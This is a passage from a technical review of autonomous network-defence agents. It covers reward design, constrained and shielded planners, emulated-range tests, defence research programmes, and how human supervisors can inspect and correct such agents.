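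These are the average numbers of compromised machines in Yawning Titan, for PPO policies that could also place decoys:

| Reward | All network sizes | 50 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 6.58 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 9.75 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 16.06 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 26.76 |

The sparse negative reward did worst because a defender sees fewer complete compromises as it improves, and so has less to learn from. The sign of the reward mattered much less than its structure. On the 10-machine network, subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward at every step changed the results only slightly, and a dense positive reward did about as well as the dense negative one.

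But a count of compromised machines doesn't include the disruption the defender causes. When the attacker moved first, policies trained with either of the two best rewards used Restore at all 100 steps. Policies trained with the complex dense reward, which subtracted half a point for each Restore, used it 81 times. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive policies placed decoys at 99 steps and used Restore less than once per episode. Their reward did not favour the less disruptive action, so they used whichever worked.

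### Fewer compromises, more attacks on the factory

The MiniCAGE results show more clearly what each reward favoured:

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Attacks on the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
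| Root access to support servers per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Restores per episode | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |
| Mean CAGE-2 reward per step | −1.37 | −1.01 | −2.25 | −0.99 |

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, provided that the rewards match the defender's goal and the agent earns them often enough to learn. Policies trained with sparse positive rewards had the fewest compromised machines and mostly confined the attacker to office workstations. However, they allowed about nine times as many attacks on the operational server as policies trained with the standard reward, and their worst results were worse. Their measure of compromised machines counts a workstation and the operational server equally, so the ranking of rewards also depends on a choice of weights.

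The policies trained with the standard reward were also weak. They lost about 99 points per episode, whereas CARDIFF-PPO lost 13.69 against the same attacker in tests by Hammar and colleagues. Each Restore deducts a point, so CARDIFF-PPO can't have averaged more than 13.69 Restores, compared with almost 86 here. Constant restoring therefore isn't the best strategy under the standard reward, and a better-trained policy would have avoided it. The comparison shows which rewards were easier to learn from with mostly default training settings, but not what the best policy for each reward would do.

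Some of the published figures also conflict. The Restores and root accesses to servers listed for the standard reward should add up to a penalty of at least 115 points per episode, but the policies reportedly lost 99.

### What carries over to planners

Bates and colleagues tested only trained policies, so any conclusion about planners is an inference. Their findings about what a reward leaves out should also apply to planners. If the reward doesn't penalise a Restore, a planner will restore a machine at any probability of compromise above zero, unless it has a better use for the time. The sparse positive reward also gives a planner no reason to protect the other machines when it can't clean one of them, because every simulated future then has a reward of zero.

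Turn order should also affect planners. With the sparse positive-negative reward, the average number of compromised machines in Yawning Titan rose from 0.90 when the attacker always moved first to 4.50 when the order was random. A planner whose simulator always lets the defender respond before the attacker's next move would underestimate the risk to a real network.

The sparse negative reward would probably suit a planner badly. If no simulation reaches an attack on the operational server, as can happen with short rollouts like C-POMCP's, every action scores zero and the search can't choose between them. With a dense reward, scores differ earlier, so a short search can compare actions.

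The findings about training reliability apply only to trained policies. For example, adding a constant to every reward can disrupt PPO by causing large errors in its value estimates, which outweigh the updates to the policy. In a search whose simulations all have the same length, the constant changes every action's value by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

### Putting a budget on disruption

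A planner will accept downtime if the predicted damage is high enough, however large the penalty for downtime. A hard limit prevents this. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden actions, which the designer removes from the planner's options before the search begins. C-POMCP's pruning already rules out Restore actions on machines that appear clean.

A budget is more flexible. In a constrained POMDP, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost at each step, and has to maximise

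E[Σ γᵗ × reward], subject to E[Σ γᵗ × cost] ≤ budget

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, extended POMCP to this problem. Their algorithm, CC-POMCP, stores a mean reward and a mean cost for every action in the tree. It selects actions by

mean reward − λ × mean cost + exploration bonus

After each simulation, the algorithm raises the penalty λ if the action that currently looks best would exceed the budget, and lowers it if that action would use less than the budget. After each real action, it calculates the remaining budget.

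In the Restore example, suppose the reward counts only damage and the designer sets a budget of 0.3 Restores on average for this decision. The search then finds λ, the penalty on each Restore. At λ = 0, Restore is better but exceeds the budget, so λ rises. Above 1.5, waiting is better and uses none of the budget, so λ falls. It settles near 1.5, where the two actions are equally good, and CC-POMCP chooses Restore 30% of the time.

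Blocking every action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget works badly. Lee and colleagues tested this on a robot that collects rocks, with a cost budget of 1. Early simulations contain many random actions, so nearly every option appeared to exceed the budget and the planner acted at random. Its average cost was 12.74 on the smallest map, compared with 0.79 for CC-POMCP. CC-POMCP also stayed within the budget on a map with more than seven million states, where its cost was 0.69.

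But the budget limits only the average cost. A defender allowed an average of five Restores per episode could use 50 in one episode and none in the next nine. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how such budgets can produce pathological behaviour and proposes limits on expected cost that depend on what has happened so far. The cost estimates also come from the simulator, so if a Restore takes longer on the real network than in the simulator, the planner can exceed its budget.

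### Checking actions against rules

A shield is a program that blocks actions that break a rule. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) built one for POMCP in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*. An expert writes a rule but leaves a value in it unspecified. For a network, the rule might be "restore a headquarters server only if the probability of compromise is at least x", where x must be at least 0.5. A solver then chooses the value of x that makes the rule agree with as many of the planner's past decisions as possible.

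Before each search, the shield compares the belief state with the rules and removes any first action that breaks them. It allows small deviations, so a probability just below a threshold doesn't block an otherwise sensible action. The search then chooses among the remaining actions. If none remain, the planner takes a default action that the designer considers safe.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the shield on a planner they had deliberately misconfigured. In the Tiger problem, an agent chooses between two doors. It gains 10 points if it opens the one with the treasure and loses 100 if it opens the one with the tiger. It can listen first, for a one-point penalty, but it mishears 15% of the time. The search's exploration constant should be 110, the full range of rewards. Setting it to 40 reduced the average score from 3.70 to −4.17, because the search settled on an action too early. The shield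 restored the score to 3.70, even though the solver had learned the rule's thresholds from the faulty planner's decisions. A designer who raises a penalty without adjusting the constant could cause the same fault in a network defender.

The second test used a robot that had to drive quickly without hitting obstacles. With the correct constant, the shield changed only 7 of 3,500 decisions and raised the score from 24.7 to 26.0. With a badly wrong constant, the shield made no statistically significant difference, because its rule covered only the highest speed and the robot also made mistakes at lower speeds.

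A shield of this kind relies on the planner's belief state, so it can't correct that belief when it no longer reflects what the attacker is doing. It also checks only the first action of each simulated future. The search may therefore choose to wait, based on simulations in which it restores the machine at the next step, even though the shield will block that Restore.

Other shields give stronger guarantees. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) presents four shields for the POMCP planner, meant to ensure with certainty that it avoids forbidden states and still reaches a goal. On benchmark problems, the planner did both with little added computing time, but the guarantee holds only if the model is correct.

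A shield also has to stay in place after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that policies trained with a shield broke more safety rules once it was removed than conventionally trained policies did. If a designer added limits to ACDZero's search, the fast policy that imitates the search would probably need its own check.

### Tests on network defence

No published study appears to have tested CC-POMCP or a shielded POMCP on network defence. The closest planning work is *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, which limits the time allowed for recovery and shows how to convert the constrained problem into a series of ordinary POMDPs.

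Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, tested a shield on a simulated network of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The defender had to obey two rules:

- the attacker must never have compromised or destroyed both the database and the backup server at the same time;
- at least three machines must stay in operation.

The program starts with an unsafe set containing every state that breaks a rule, then works backwards. It adds a state where the attacker moves next if any move leads into the set, and a state where the defender moves next if every move does. Of 150,000 states, 100,000 already broke a rule, and the attacker could force a violation from another 26,270. The shield kept the defender within the remaining 23,730.

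Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender against each other by reinforcement learning, without tree search. The defender kept an average of 53.9% of machines clean. This fell to 22.7% when they added links between machines, although the defender still never broke a rule. A shield can therefore prevent specific disasters without producing a good defence. The test was much easier than defending a real network, because both sides could see every machine and the result of every action was certain.

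### What a limit can cost

A limit can block the only response that would stop an attack. Suppose the defender in the five-machine network has already isolated the web server and the workstation, and the attacker controls the gateway and the database. Isolating the database would protect the backup server but leave only two machines in operation, so the second rule forbids it. After any action the rule allows, the attacker can spread to the backup server, which would break the first rule. The shield would normally keep the defender out of this position, but a real defender that detects an intrusion late could start there.

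When Hsain and Almuhammadi required only two machines to stay running, the average share of clean machines rose from 53.9% to 77.9%, but they caution that the new rule guarantees less.

A tight budget can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on the video game Pong, where moving the paddle away from the centre used up a budget. With a budget too large to matter, it won 21–0. With a budget of 30, it drew on average. With a budget of 20, it lost by about 20 to 2 and still exceeded the budget.

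Fixed rules also don't account for how much an attack could damage. Suppose a rule allows a Restore only when the probability of compromise is at least 50%. If the probability is 15% and the attacker could destroy backups worth 2,000 points, the expected loss from waiting is 300 points and a Restore loses 1, but the rule blocks the Restore. A designer could add an exception for backup servers or let a person override the rule, but a person may take longer to respond than the attacker needs to reach the backups.

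## How close are these agents to use on real networks?

Many organisations already let software isolate or reimage a machine without waiting for a person, but that software follows playbooks. Rice and colleagues know of no trained response policy in production, and they cite surveys that place learned defence at the research stage. Some commercial products that coordinate security tools have begun to use machine learning to choose responses, so automated response as a whole is further along than reinforcement learning.

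Tree-search agents are no closer to use on real networks. Hammar and colleagues evaluated C-POMCP only on CAGE-2, and Li and colleagues tested ACDZero only on CAGE-4. The rollout planner that defended eight virtual machines came closer than either, but it looks ahead without building a search tree.

A defender usually has to move from the simulator to an emulated network before it reaches production. This is a closed test range where machines, often virtual, run real operating systems and security tools. Most of the evidence about this step comes from trained policies, but planners would face many of the same problems.

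### From the simulator to a test range

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a training simulator based on attack graphs and tests its defenders only in simulation. It calls an evaluation in an emulated network "a major work in itself, without much precedent".

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents on an emulated network of 37 machines at a test range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The earlier emulated tests they found all used fewer than ten machines. They trained the agents' policies in a simulator for 2 million steps, using a graph neural network that can handle a changing number of machines. Each policy then defended the emulated network for two hours against Lore, an automated attack tool, while simulated users sent emails and opened files.

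The defender's observations were much messier than in a simulator. A monitoring tool called Wazuh collected the logs, and another program translated its alerts into the attack steps that the policy had seen in training. The machine where the attacker started had no sensor, so the defender could not see it or act on it. Some alerts arrived after the defender had shut down the machine they concerned, and some of its commands never arrived.

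The defender also had only two commands, one to power off a machine and one to block its traffic to other subnets. It couldn't analyse a machine, remove malware, start a decoy or restore a clean copy, so most of the actions used by a policy trained on CAGE-2 would be unavailable. A planner would have a similar problem if its simulator included a one-step Restore but the real tools could only switch the machine off.

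Other researchers try to reduce these differences before training begins. Cyberwheel uses the same configuration for its simulator and its virtual machines, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes an agent whose policy chooses from a small, fixed set of actions. The agent then uses alerts that a real network could supply to decide which host each action applies to. The study took place in the CAGE-4 simulator, not on a real network.

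### What false alerts cost

Nyberg and colleagues counted two kinds of penalty points at each step. A machine under the attacker's control added points for the confidentiality and integrity of its data. A machine that the defender had switched off added points for lost availability, and a machine cut off from other subnets added half as many. The defender checked for alerts every 30 seconds, so a two-hour test had about 240 steps. A machine with an availability rating of 4 would therefore add about 960 points if the defender switched it off at the start and left it off.

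The researchers compared two trained policies with a fixed rule that acted on every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience in log analysis. One policy had trained with false and missing alerts, each at a rate of 1%. The table gives average costs with simulated users active, so lower is better. The guided attacker headed for a payroll server, while the exploratory one chose its targets more randomly.

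| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained policy | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Policy trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
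| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

All three programs contained the attacks fairly well but caused far more disruption than the people did. Against the guided attacker, the better policy prevented 1,228 points of damage but caused 4,157 points of disruption. An attack would have to do about 3.4 times as much damage for that policy to be worth using. Even the people did no better against this attacker than if they had done nothing, because it compromised few valuable machines.

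Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can outperform the fixed rule, but only the policy trained with false alerts did so. The other policy did worse than the rule against both attackers, whether or not users were active, so a small change to the simulator determined whether training was useful. The simulated error rate was still too low. When users were active, the range produced false alerts at an average rate of 3.3% per attack step, or about eight false alerts for each attack step over two hours.

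The comparison with people is less certain. Only three people faced the guided attacker, and only two faced the exploratory one. They also had plenty of time, because Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals on an undefended network, and a faster attack would favour the programs.

The researchers also removed up to three machines from the network at random, and this did not significantly change any defender's performance. The result supports their claim that the policies can handle some changes without retraining, but the test was mild because none of the removed machines was on the guided attacker's list of targets.

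### From the test range to production

A test range still has conveniences that a company's network lacks. Nyberg and colleagues restored all the machines to the same saved state before each test and used the attacker's own log to see which machines it had controlled. A company can't reset its network to undo a bad decision. It may also never learn whether a machine that its defender switched off was compromised, so it would struggle to calculate the defender's score.

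Attacks are also much rarer in production than on the range, where every scored test included one. Adding users to the guided attack raised the better policy's disruption cost from 1,541 to 4,157 points, mainly because of false alerts. Ordinary users would also trigger such alerts when there is no attack to stop. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "far from being practical" for a real organisation.

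Timing also differs on real networks. Hicks and colleagues note that scans and repairs there can take seconds or minutes, and that the attacker continues to act in the meantime. A planner's simulator needs to represent these delays, or the planner will choose actions as if repairs finish sooner than they do.

A planner would also need an accurate simulator of the company's network each time it makes a decision. Nyberg and colleagues have built part of this, with software that collects an inventory of machines, users and network connections and automatically turns it into a model of the network. However, *The MAL Simulator* leaves a full comparison of the simulator's predictions with the emulated network to later work.

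### The British defence programme

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds a research programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, which aims to protect military platforms and networks. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* explains that Frazer-Nash Consultancy leads the work on defender agents, while QinetiQ provides the test environments and evaluates the agents. Most public information about the results comes from these companies.

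In 2024, Ian Miles of Frazer-Nash described CAESAR, an environment with a simulator and an emulated network on Amazon's cloud service. The defender acts through Elastic Security, a commercial tool that can run commands on each machine. The attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a tool that professional testers use to imitate intruders. Miles's *AI vs. AI* reports that training was more than 1,000 times faster in the simulator than on a real system, so an hour of simulated training replaces about six weeks on real machines.

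The researchers had GPT-4 generate 80 networks, with an average of 24 computers each, to avoid overfitting to one layout. They kept 20 for evaluation. Defenders trained on more networks did better on the unfamiliar ones, but both sets came from the same language model and may resemble each other more than real networks do. Miles also announced the first successful transfer of agents from CAESAR's simulator to its emulated network, but gave no scores for them.

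Another project, which Frazer-Nash Consultancy calls a "Cyber First Aid" demonstrator, tested a defender on physical equipment. It is intended to contain an attack until specialists can repair the damage. On a testbed with laptops, servers, sensors and a robot, the trained agent blocked connections from the attacking machines, and the programme's researchers judged its responses comparable to a human defender's. This shows that a trained policy can operate real security controls, but a few successful responses are not enough to estimate how often it would interrupt legitimate work. By 2024, the largest network that any of the programme's trained agents had successfully defended had about 20 machines.

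QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a later project in which three other companies trained agents in a simulator called PrimAITE. QinetiQ then tested the best agent in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment that uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Both environments represented a military communication network with two types of attacker and a range of users. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO symposium paper that reports some success in transferring agents from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, but also a significant engineering effort.

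QinetiQ has also developed a six-phase process for deciding whether such an agent is safe and fit for purpose. Evaluators repeatedly identify risks, test the agent and update their estimates. A benchmark score could be evidence in this process, but wouldn't be enough to approve an agent for use.

### DARPA's CASTLE programme

In October 2022, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), a programme that funds realistic training environments as well as defensive agents (DARPA, 2022). DARPA also promises public datasets that researchers could use to compare defences after the programme ends.

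DARPA's CASTLE programme is meant to go beyond simulation. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reports that separate contractors build the simulator, the emulated network and the agents. The companies that design the agents must also show that their agents work on part of an existing network. DARPA does not appear to have published results from such a test.

The CASTLE programme funded the published research on C-POMCP. It also supports a group led by Vanderbilt University with a four-year grant of $6.89 million, according to *DARPA CASTLE*, a page by one of the researchers. The group is working on defenders trained by reinforcement learning and on testbeds for industrial systems. C-POMCP is a strong planner for CAGE-2, but its results provide no evidence about the final step of moving to a working network.

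### How much a search delay matters

C-POMCP needs 5 to 15 seconds of search per action to perform as well as CARDIFF-PPO, which chooses an action in about 0.0001 seconds. This delay does no harm in CAGE-2, because the attacker can't move until the defender has chosen, but an attacker on a real network wouldn't wait for the search to finish.

If an intruder types commands by hand and acts once every five minutes, a 15-second search takes only 5% of the time between actions. A script that acts once a second could take 15 actions during the same search, and would probably gain root access before the defender could use Remove.

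The search delay matters less when the rest of the response is slow. Suppose the defender checks for alerts every 30 seconds, as on the Swedish range, so an alert waits 15 seconds on average, and a planner then searches for 15 seconds. If reimaging the machine takes five minutes, a trained policy finishes after about 315 seconds and the planner after about 330, a difference of about 5%. If the response is a one-second firewall change, the totals are 16 and 31 seconds, so searching almost doubles the response time.

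If a spreading attack called for ten separate decisions, C-POMCP would take 50 to 150 seconds to make them, and the belief state behind the first plan might be out of date before the last decision. A much shorter search would avoid this, but C-POMCP scored many points lower with one in long CAGE-2 episodes.

The agents also differ in how much computing time they need. A defender that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. C-POMCP would need 4 to 12 hours of computing time for those decisions, while CARDIFF-PPO would need about 0.3 seconds. Hammar and colleagues ran C-POMCP on an M2 Ultra, a powerful desktop processor. C-POMCP's computing time may be acceptable for a company, especially if the planner searches only when new alerts arrive.

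Using both methods could reduce the delay. A trained policy could immediately block a suspicious connection, giving a planner time to decide whether to reimage the machine. ACDZero avoids the delay altogether because it searches only during training.

Planners that use language models are slower still. Gao, Hammar and Li's planner took four minutes per action, which may be fast enough to plan a recovery lasting hours, but not to stop an attacker who reaches another machine every minute.

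### Defending a vehicle that has lost contact

The case for letting an agent act alone is strongest when nobody can reach it. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) make this case for a NATO research group in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. They consider a military vehicle, ship or drone whose onboard computers may contain enemy malware.

Ordinary cyber defence sends data to a central location, where specialists investigate and respond. In a battle, the enemy may jam a vehicle's communications, or its crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. The crew is unlikely to have the skills or time to remove malware, and a drone has no crew. Kott and colleagues therefore propose an agent that runs on the vehicle's computers and can detect malware, plan a response of several steps and carry it out without help. When communications work,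 a remote controller should be able to observe the agent, direct it and change its actions.

Their design separates sensing, planning, action, cooperation with other agents, and learning. The planning part is much like the planners described earlier, since it has to anticipate the results of possible actions. But the malware may look for the agent and try to destroy it, so the agent also has to hide, which CAGE-2 and CAGE-4 don't test.

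An appendix titled "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA" gives a hypothetical timeline of agents' actions. In 28 seconds, a planner with C-POMCP's search times could make between one and five decisions, though it might make fewer on a small onboard computer. Losing communications also makes it harder to update the planner's simulator, and being able to update it was the planner's main advantage over trained policies when CAGE-2's decoys stopped working. Miles expects limited connectivity to hinder retraining too, so planners and trained policies may both have to face new attacks with the simulator or policy they had when they lost contact.

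Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may delete important data or disable friendly software by mistake. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. The agent could take destructive actions only on the computer where it runs, and rules of engagement would control them. This argument applies much less to an office network, where staff can usually still reach the machines and an unnecessary shutdown may do more harm than a short delay.

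## What can a human supervisor see and correct?

A person can approve each of a defender agent's actions in advance ("human in the loop"), watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"), or review its decisions afterwards. Which of these is practical depends on how fast the attacker moves and how easily someone can undo the agent's mistakes.

### How much time each kind of oversight needs

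Approval works only if the attacker is slower than the approver. If an analyst needs two minutes to read a request and decide, an intruder working by hand will often still be on the same machine, but a script that acts once a second will have taken 120 more actions.

Requests could also arrive faster than an analyst can answer them. Rice and colleagues recorded KEEP making about 77 Restores and 103 Removes in each CAGE-4 episode. If each of the 500 steps lasted 30 seconds, as on the Swedish test range, an episode would take just over four hours and the analyst would receive a request every 83 seconds on average. Spending two minutes on each request would take six hours in total.

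With intervention, the agent acts at once, and the supervisor only needs enough time to notice a mistake and reverse it. This can work even against a fast attack if the action is easy to undo. A supervisor can lift a firewall block in seconds, but reimaging a machine destroys local files and evidence of the intrusion. In CAGE-4 nobody can cancel an action once it has begun, so a supervisor who disagrees with a Restore has to wait five steps for it to finish.

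The agent can also fail to act. The supervisor then has to spot the intrusion the agent missed, and the attacker keeps moving in the meantime. Correcting this kind of mistake takes almost as long as defending the network by hand.

A supervisor who reviews the agent's decisions afterwards is under no time pressure, but can't stop an attack that has already finished. This kind of review is most useful when an intrusion lasts for weeks or the attacker returns, because the supervisor can correct the planner's simulator, penalties or rules before its next decision.

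### What a search can show

A planner such as C-POMCP leaves a record of how it reached each choice. At the root of its tree, every action has a visit count and a mean value, and the branches below contain the simulated futures. In the earlier example with one workstation and one server, the mean values were −4.0 for Restore, −4.5 for Analyse and −5.2 for Wait, so a supervisor could see that Analyse was a fairly close alternative. The branch below Wait would show that its value is low because the attacker gains root on the workstation and moves on to the server.

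A supervisor can also inspect the belief state and correct it. In an earlier example, an alert raised the estimated chance of a compromise from 10% to 47%, which made Restore the best action. An analyst who knew that a scheduled backup had caused the alert could set the estimate back to 10%, and the planner would choose Analyse instead. The correction takes effect at the next search and needs no retraining. CARDIFF-PPO keeps no such estimate, so an analyst could only override its action.

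An interface would have to pick a few simulated futures to display. The most visited ones show what the planner is likely to do, but they can leave out a rare disaster. In the earlier example of the backups, waiting looks safe in all but one simulation in 500. Listing the worst result beside the mean would reveal the danger if the search had simulated the attack at least once. Nobody appears to have tested such a display with security analysts.

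### How the display can mislead

Every figure in the tree comes from the planner's model. If a machine is compromised in none of C-POMCP's particles, the display will show its risk as 0%, and every simulated future will start with that machine clean. A longer search would only make these figures more consistent with one another. To check them, the supervisor needs evidence from outside the tree, such as whether the alerts that arrive match those the model predicted.

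Visit counts can also overstate the evidence for an action. The rule that ACDZero uses during training gives more simulations to actions that its network already favours. If two actions had equal estimated values throughout the search but prior probabilities of 80% and 20%, the rule would assign them 13 and 3 of the 16 simulations. A supervisor might conclude that the first action was clearly better, although the search found no difference between them. Showing the priors and mean values beside the visit counts would prevent this mistake.

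ACDZero's simulated futures would be hard to read because Li and colleagues don't train its hidden states to reproduce what happens on the network. A supervisor could see the planned actions and predicted rewards, but not which machines the attacker would control at each step.

The deployed agent is meant to run only the distilled policy, so it produces no search tree for a supervisor to inspect. An operator could run a search alongside it to produce one, but that tree would explain the search's choice, which might differ from the policy's.

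### Interpreting trained defenders

Supervisors of a trained policy have to work out its habits from its behaviour. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, did this for CARDIFF-PPO and Mindrake, which finished first and third in CAGE-2. They ran each defender for 9,000 episodes, recorded the true state of 12 machines before every defensive action, and compared successive states to see what the actions had changed. They could separate the attacker's effects from the defender's when the two acted on different machines, but usually not when both acted on the same machine in one step.

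The two defenders scored similarly but chose different actions. When there was no successful exploit to deal with, CARDIFF-PPO usually ordered a Remove and Mindrake usually started a decoy. Remove helps only on a machine where the attacker has user rights. Removes made up about 56% of CARDIFF-PPO's actions, but Removes on such machines made up only 0.26% of its actions, so fewer than one in a hundred of its Removes were useful.

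This habit doesn't lower the score in CAGE-2, where Remove carries no penalty, but in CAGE-4 each Remove would occupy an agent for three steps. A supervisor can't detect the problem from the CAGE-2 score, but can by counting useful actions.

The paper also reports that 65–70% of Restores were on machines where the attacker had only user rights. A Remove would have cleared those machines without the one-point penalty. But the defender couldn't see the true state, and a Remove fails if the attacker already has root, so some of these Restores may have been sensible precautions.

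Both defenders generally cleared a machine within one or two steps of an exploit, and decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker root access directly. However, between 40% and 45% of the attackers' attempts to gain root were on machines where they already had it, so part of the defenders' success may come from a weak opponent.

This kind of analysis suits later review. It describes how a policy behaves over thousands of episodes but doesn't explain a particular decision while the supervisor can still change it. It also needs the true state of every machine, which a company would know only for incidents that its staff had fully investigated.

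### A scripted supervisor

Rice and colleagues built their CAGE-4 recording tools to measure what a supervisor adds to a trained defender. A script played the supervisor in every run, and no human took part. The script could see which machines the attacker controlled. When it found one, it ordered the agent responsible for that machine to restore it, then waited at least 32 steps before giving that agent another order.

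In some runs, the script sent each order immediately. Because CAGE-4 discards orders to busy agents, many had no effect. In other runs, the script gave orders only to idle agents, and almost all took effect. The table shows the results against the impact-focused attacker. This attacker caused more loss than the standard one, and the last two rows give the share of that extra loss that the script recovered.

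| Measure | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a supervisor | −1,116 | −843 |
| Score, orders sent at once | −663 | −744 |
| Score, orders held until idle | −491 | −428 |
| Orders carried out, sent at once | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out, held until idle | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Extra loss recovered, sent at once | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Extra loss recovered, held until idle | 67.3% | 58.7% |

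Holding the orders improved the score by 172.7 points per episode for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. Most of the gain came from restoring machines that would otherwise have stayed compromised, and only about 12 and 21 points, respectively, came from avoiding the penalty for discarded Restores. A discarded order also started the script's 32-step wait, much as a person might move on after assuming the order had worked. A supervisor who noticed the failure and tried again would lose fewer points.

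Rice and colleagues initially concluded from their first results that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct than KEEP. With held orders, the gap in recovered losses shrank from about 35 percentage points to 9, and the intervals for the two defenders overlap. Another measure compares each result with that of a scripted defender that knows the true state. The supervisor closed 74.3% of the distance to the scripted defender's result for KEEP and 73.0% for H-MARL Expert. The apparent difference between the two arose mostly because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy 53% of the time in the first runs, compared with 39% for KEEP's.

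A similar mistake affected the advice on pacing. In a separate test with KEEP, a script that issued up to 77 orders as fast as possible scored −874, but only about 15 of the 77 orders went through. A script that spaced its orders out scored −680, so spacing seemed to make each order more effective. When both scripts waited for idle agents, the rapid one scored −328 and beat the spaced one by 163 points.

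Supervision helped much less against the standard attacker. Holding orders instead of sending them immediately raised KEEP's score by 25.3 points and H-MARL Expert's by 27.6, and much of that gain came from avoiding penalties. Compared with no supervisor, held orders improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points and H-MARL Expert's by 3.3, which could be due to chance. Orders sent immediately lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 24.3 points. Even a supervisor that always knows where the attacker is can therefore lower a defender's score if the interface loses its orders.

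Rice and colleagues also tried a setup closer to an ordinary control screen, which accepts a click while the agent is busy and carries out the order later. This did about as well as waiting for an idle agent with KEEP, but about 30 points worse with H-MARL Expert, perhaps because some orders were out of date by the time the agent could act on them.

A person would have much less information than the script. In tests of KEEP against the standard attacker, outstanding alerts covered only 52% of the cases in which the attacker held a machine, counting each machine once per step. An analyst who relied on those alerts would miss almost half of these cases and spend most of their time on clean machines. But a person might notice patterns that the script doesn't use, so these experiments can't show how much a human supervisor would add.

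### Experiments with people

Experiments with human defenders began with people working alone. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023), participants watched network alerts and chose when to analyse, remove or restore. Each participant faced either the direct attacker or the exploring one, and the direct attacker was harder to stop at first. The study measured how people learn to defend a network, which gives a baseline for later work with automated partners.

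*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested whether a model's forecasts help people choose what to defend. Eighty software and IT services workers each played 40 rounds against an attacker trained with a deep Q-network. In each round, the attacker targeted one of six storage locations in a cloud system, and the participant chose one to protect. Half the participants saw the possible rewards and the result of each round. The other half also saw the estimated probabilities of the attacker's next moves, but no recommended action. These forecasts resemble part of what a planner could show a supervisor.

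The forecasts brought no statistically reliable improvement in the share of data protected. In the last ten rounds, people with forecasts protected 1.5 percentage points more, which could easily be due to chance. The study could have missed a real benefit, because with 40 people in each group it was likely to detect only a fairly large effect. The attacker could take only one of the six places per round, so if all six held the same amount of data, even a participant who never guessed correctly would have protected about 83% of it. The participants also chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start.

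Aref and colleagues also compared the participants with two automated defenders. People did better than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, worse in the next ten and better again after that, though the results overlapped at every stage. The attacker chose mostly at random early on, so an average over all 40 rounds is a poor measure of defence against a skilled opponent. People were also more likely to protect the same place again after a success than after a failure, while the automated defenders did not show this pattern. A supervisor with this habit might trust an agent too much after a lucky success, or override it after one bad result.

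Earlier research that Aref and colleagues cite found that explanations can make people accept an AI system's advice more often without making their joint decisions more accurate. In one study, showing the system's confidence helped when that confidence was accurate and did harm when it was not. Showing the values in a search tree could do similar harm, since a planner with a wrong model can be confident and mistaken.

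The closest test of people working beside an automated network defender took place at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues) describes six teams that monitored simulated power grids while trying to stop one another from meeting their objectives. Three randomly chosen teams received a prototype of the kind of agent Kott and colleagues had proposed. The evaluation included participants' own reports of how well the prototype worked. With only three teams in each group, one unusually skilled team could change the result, and self-reports can't show how much damage the agent prevented.

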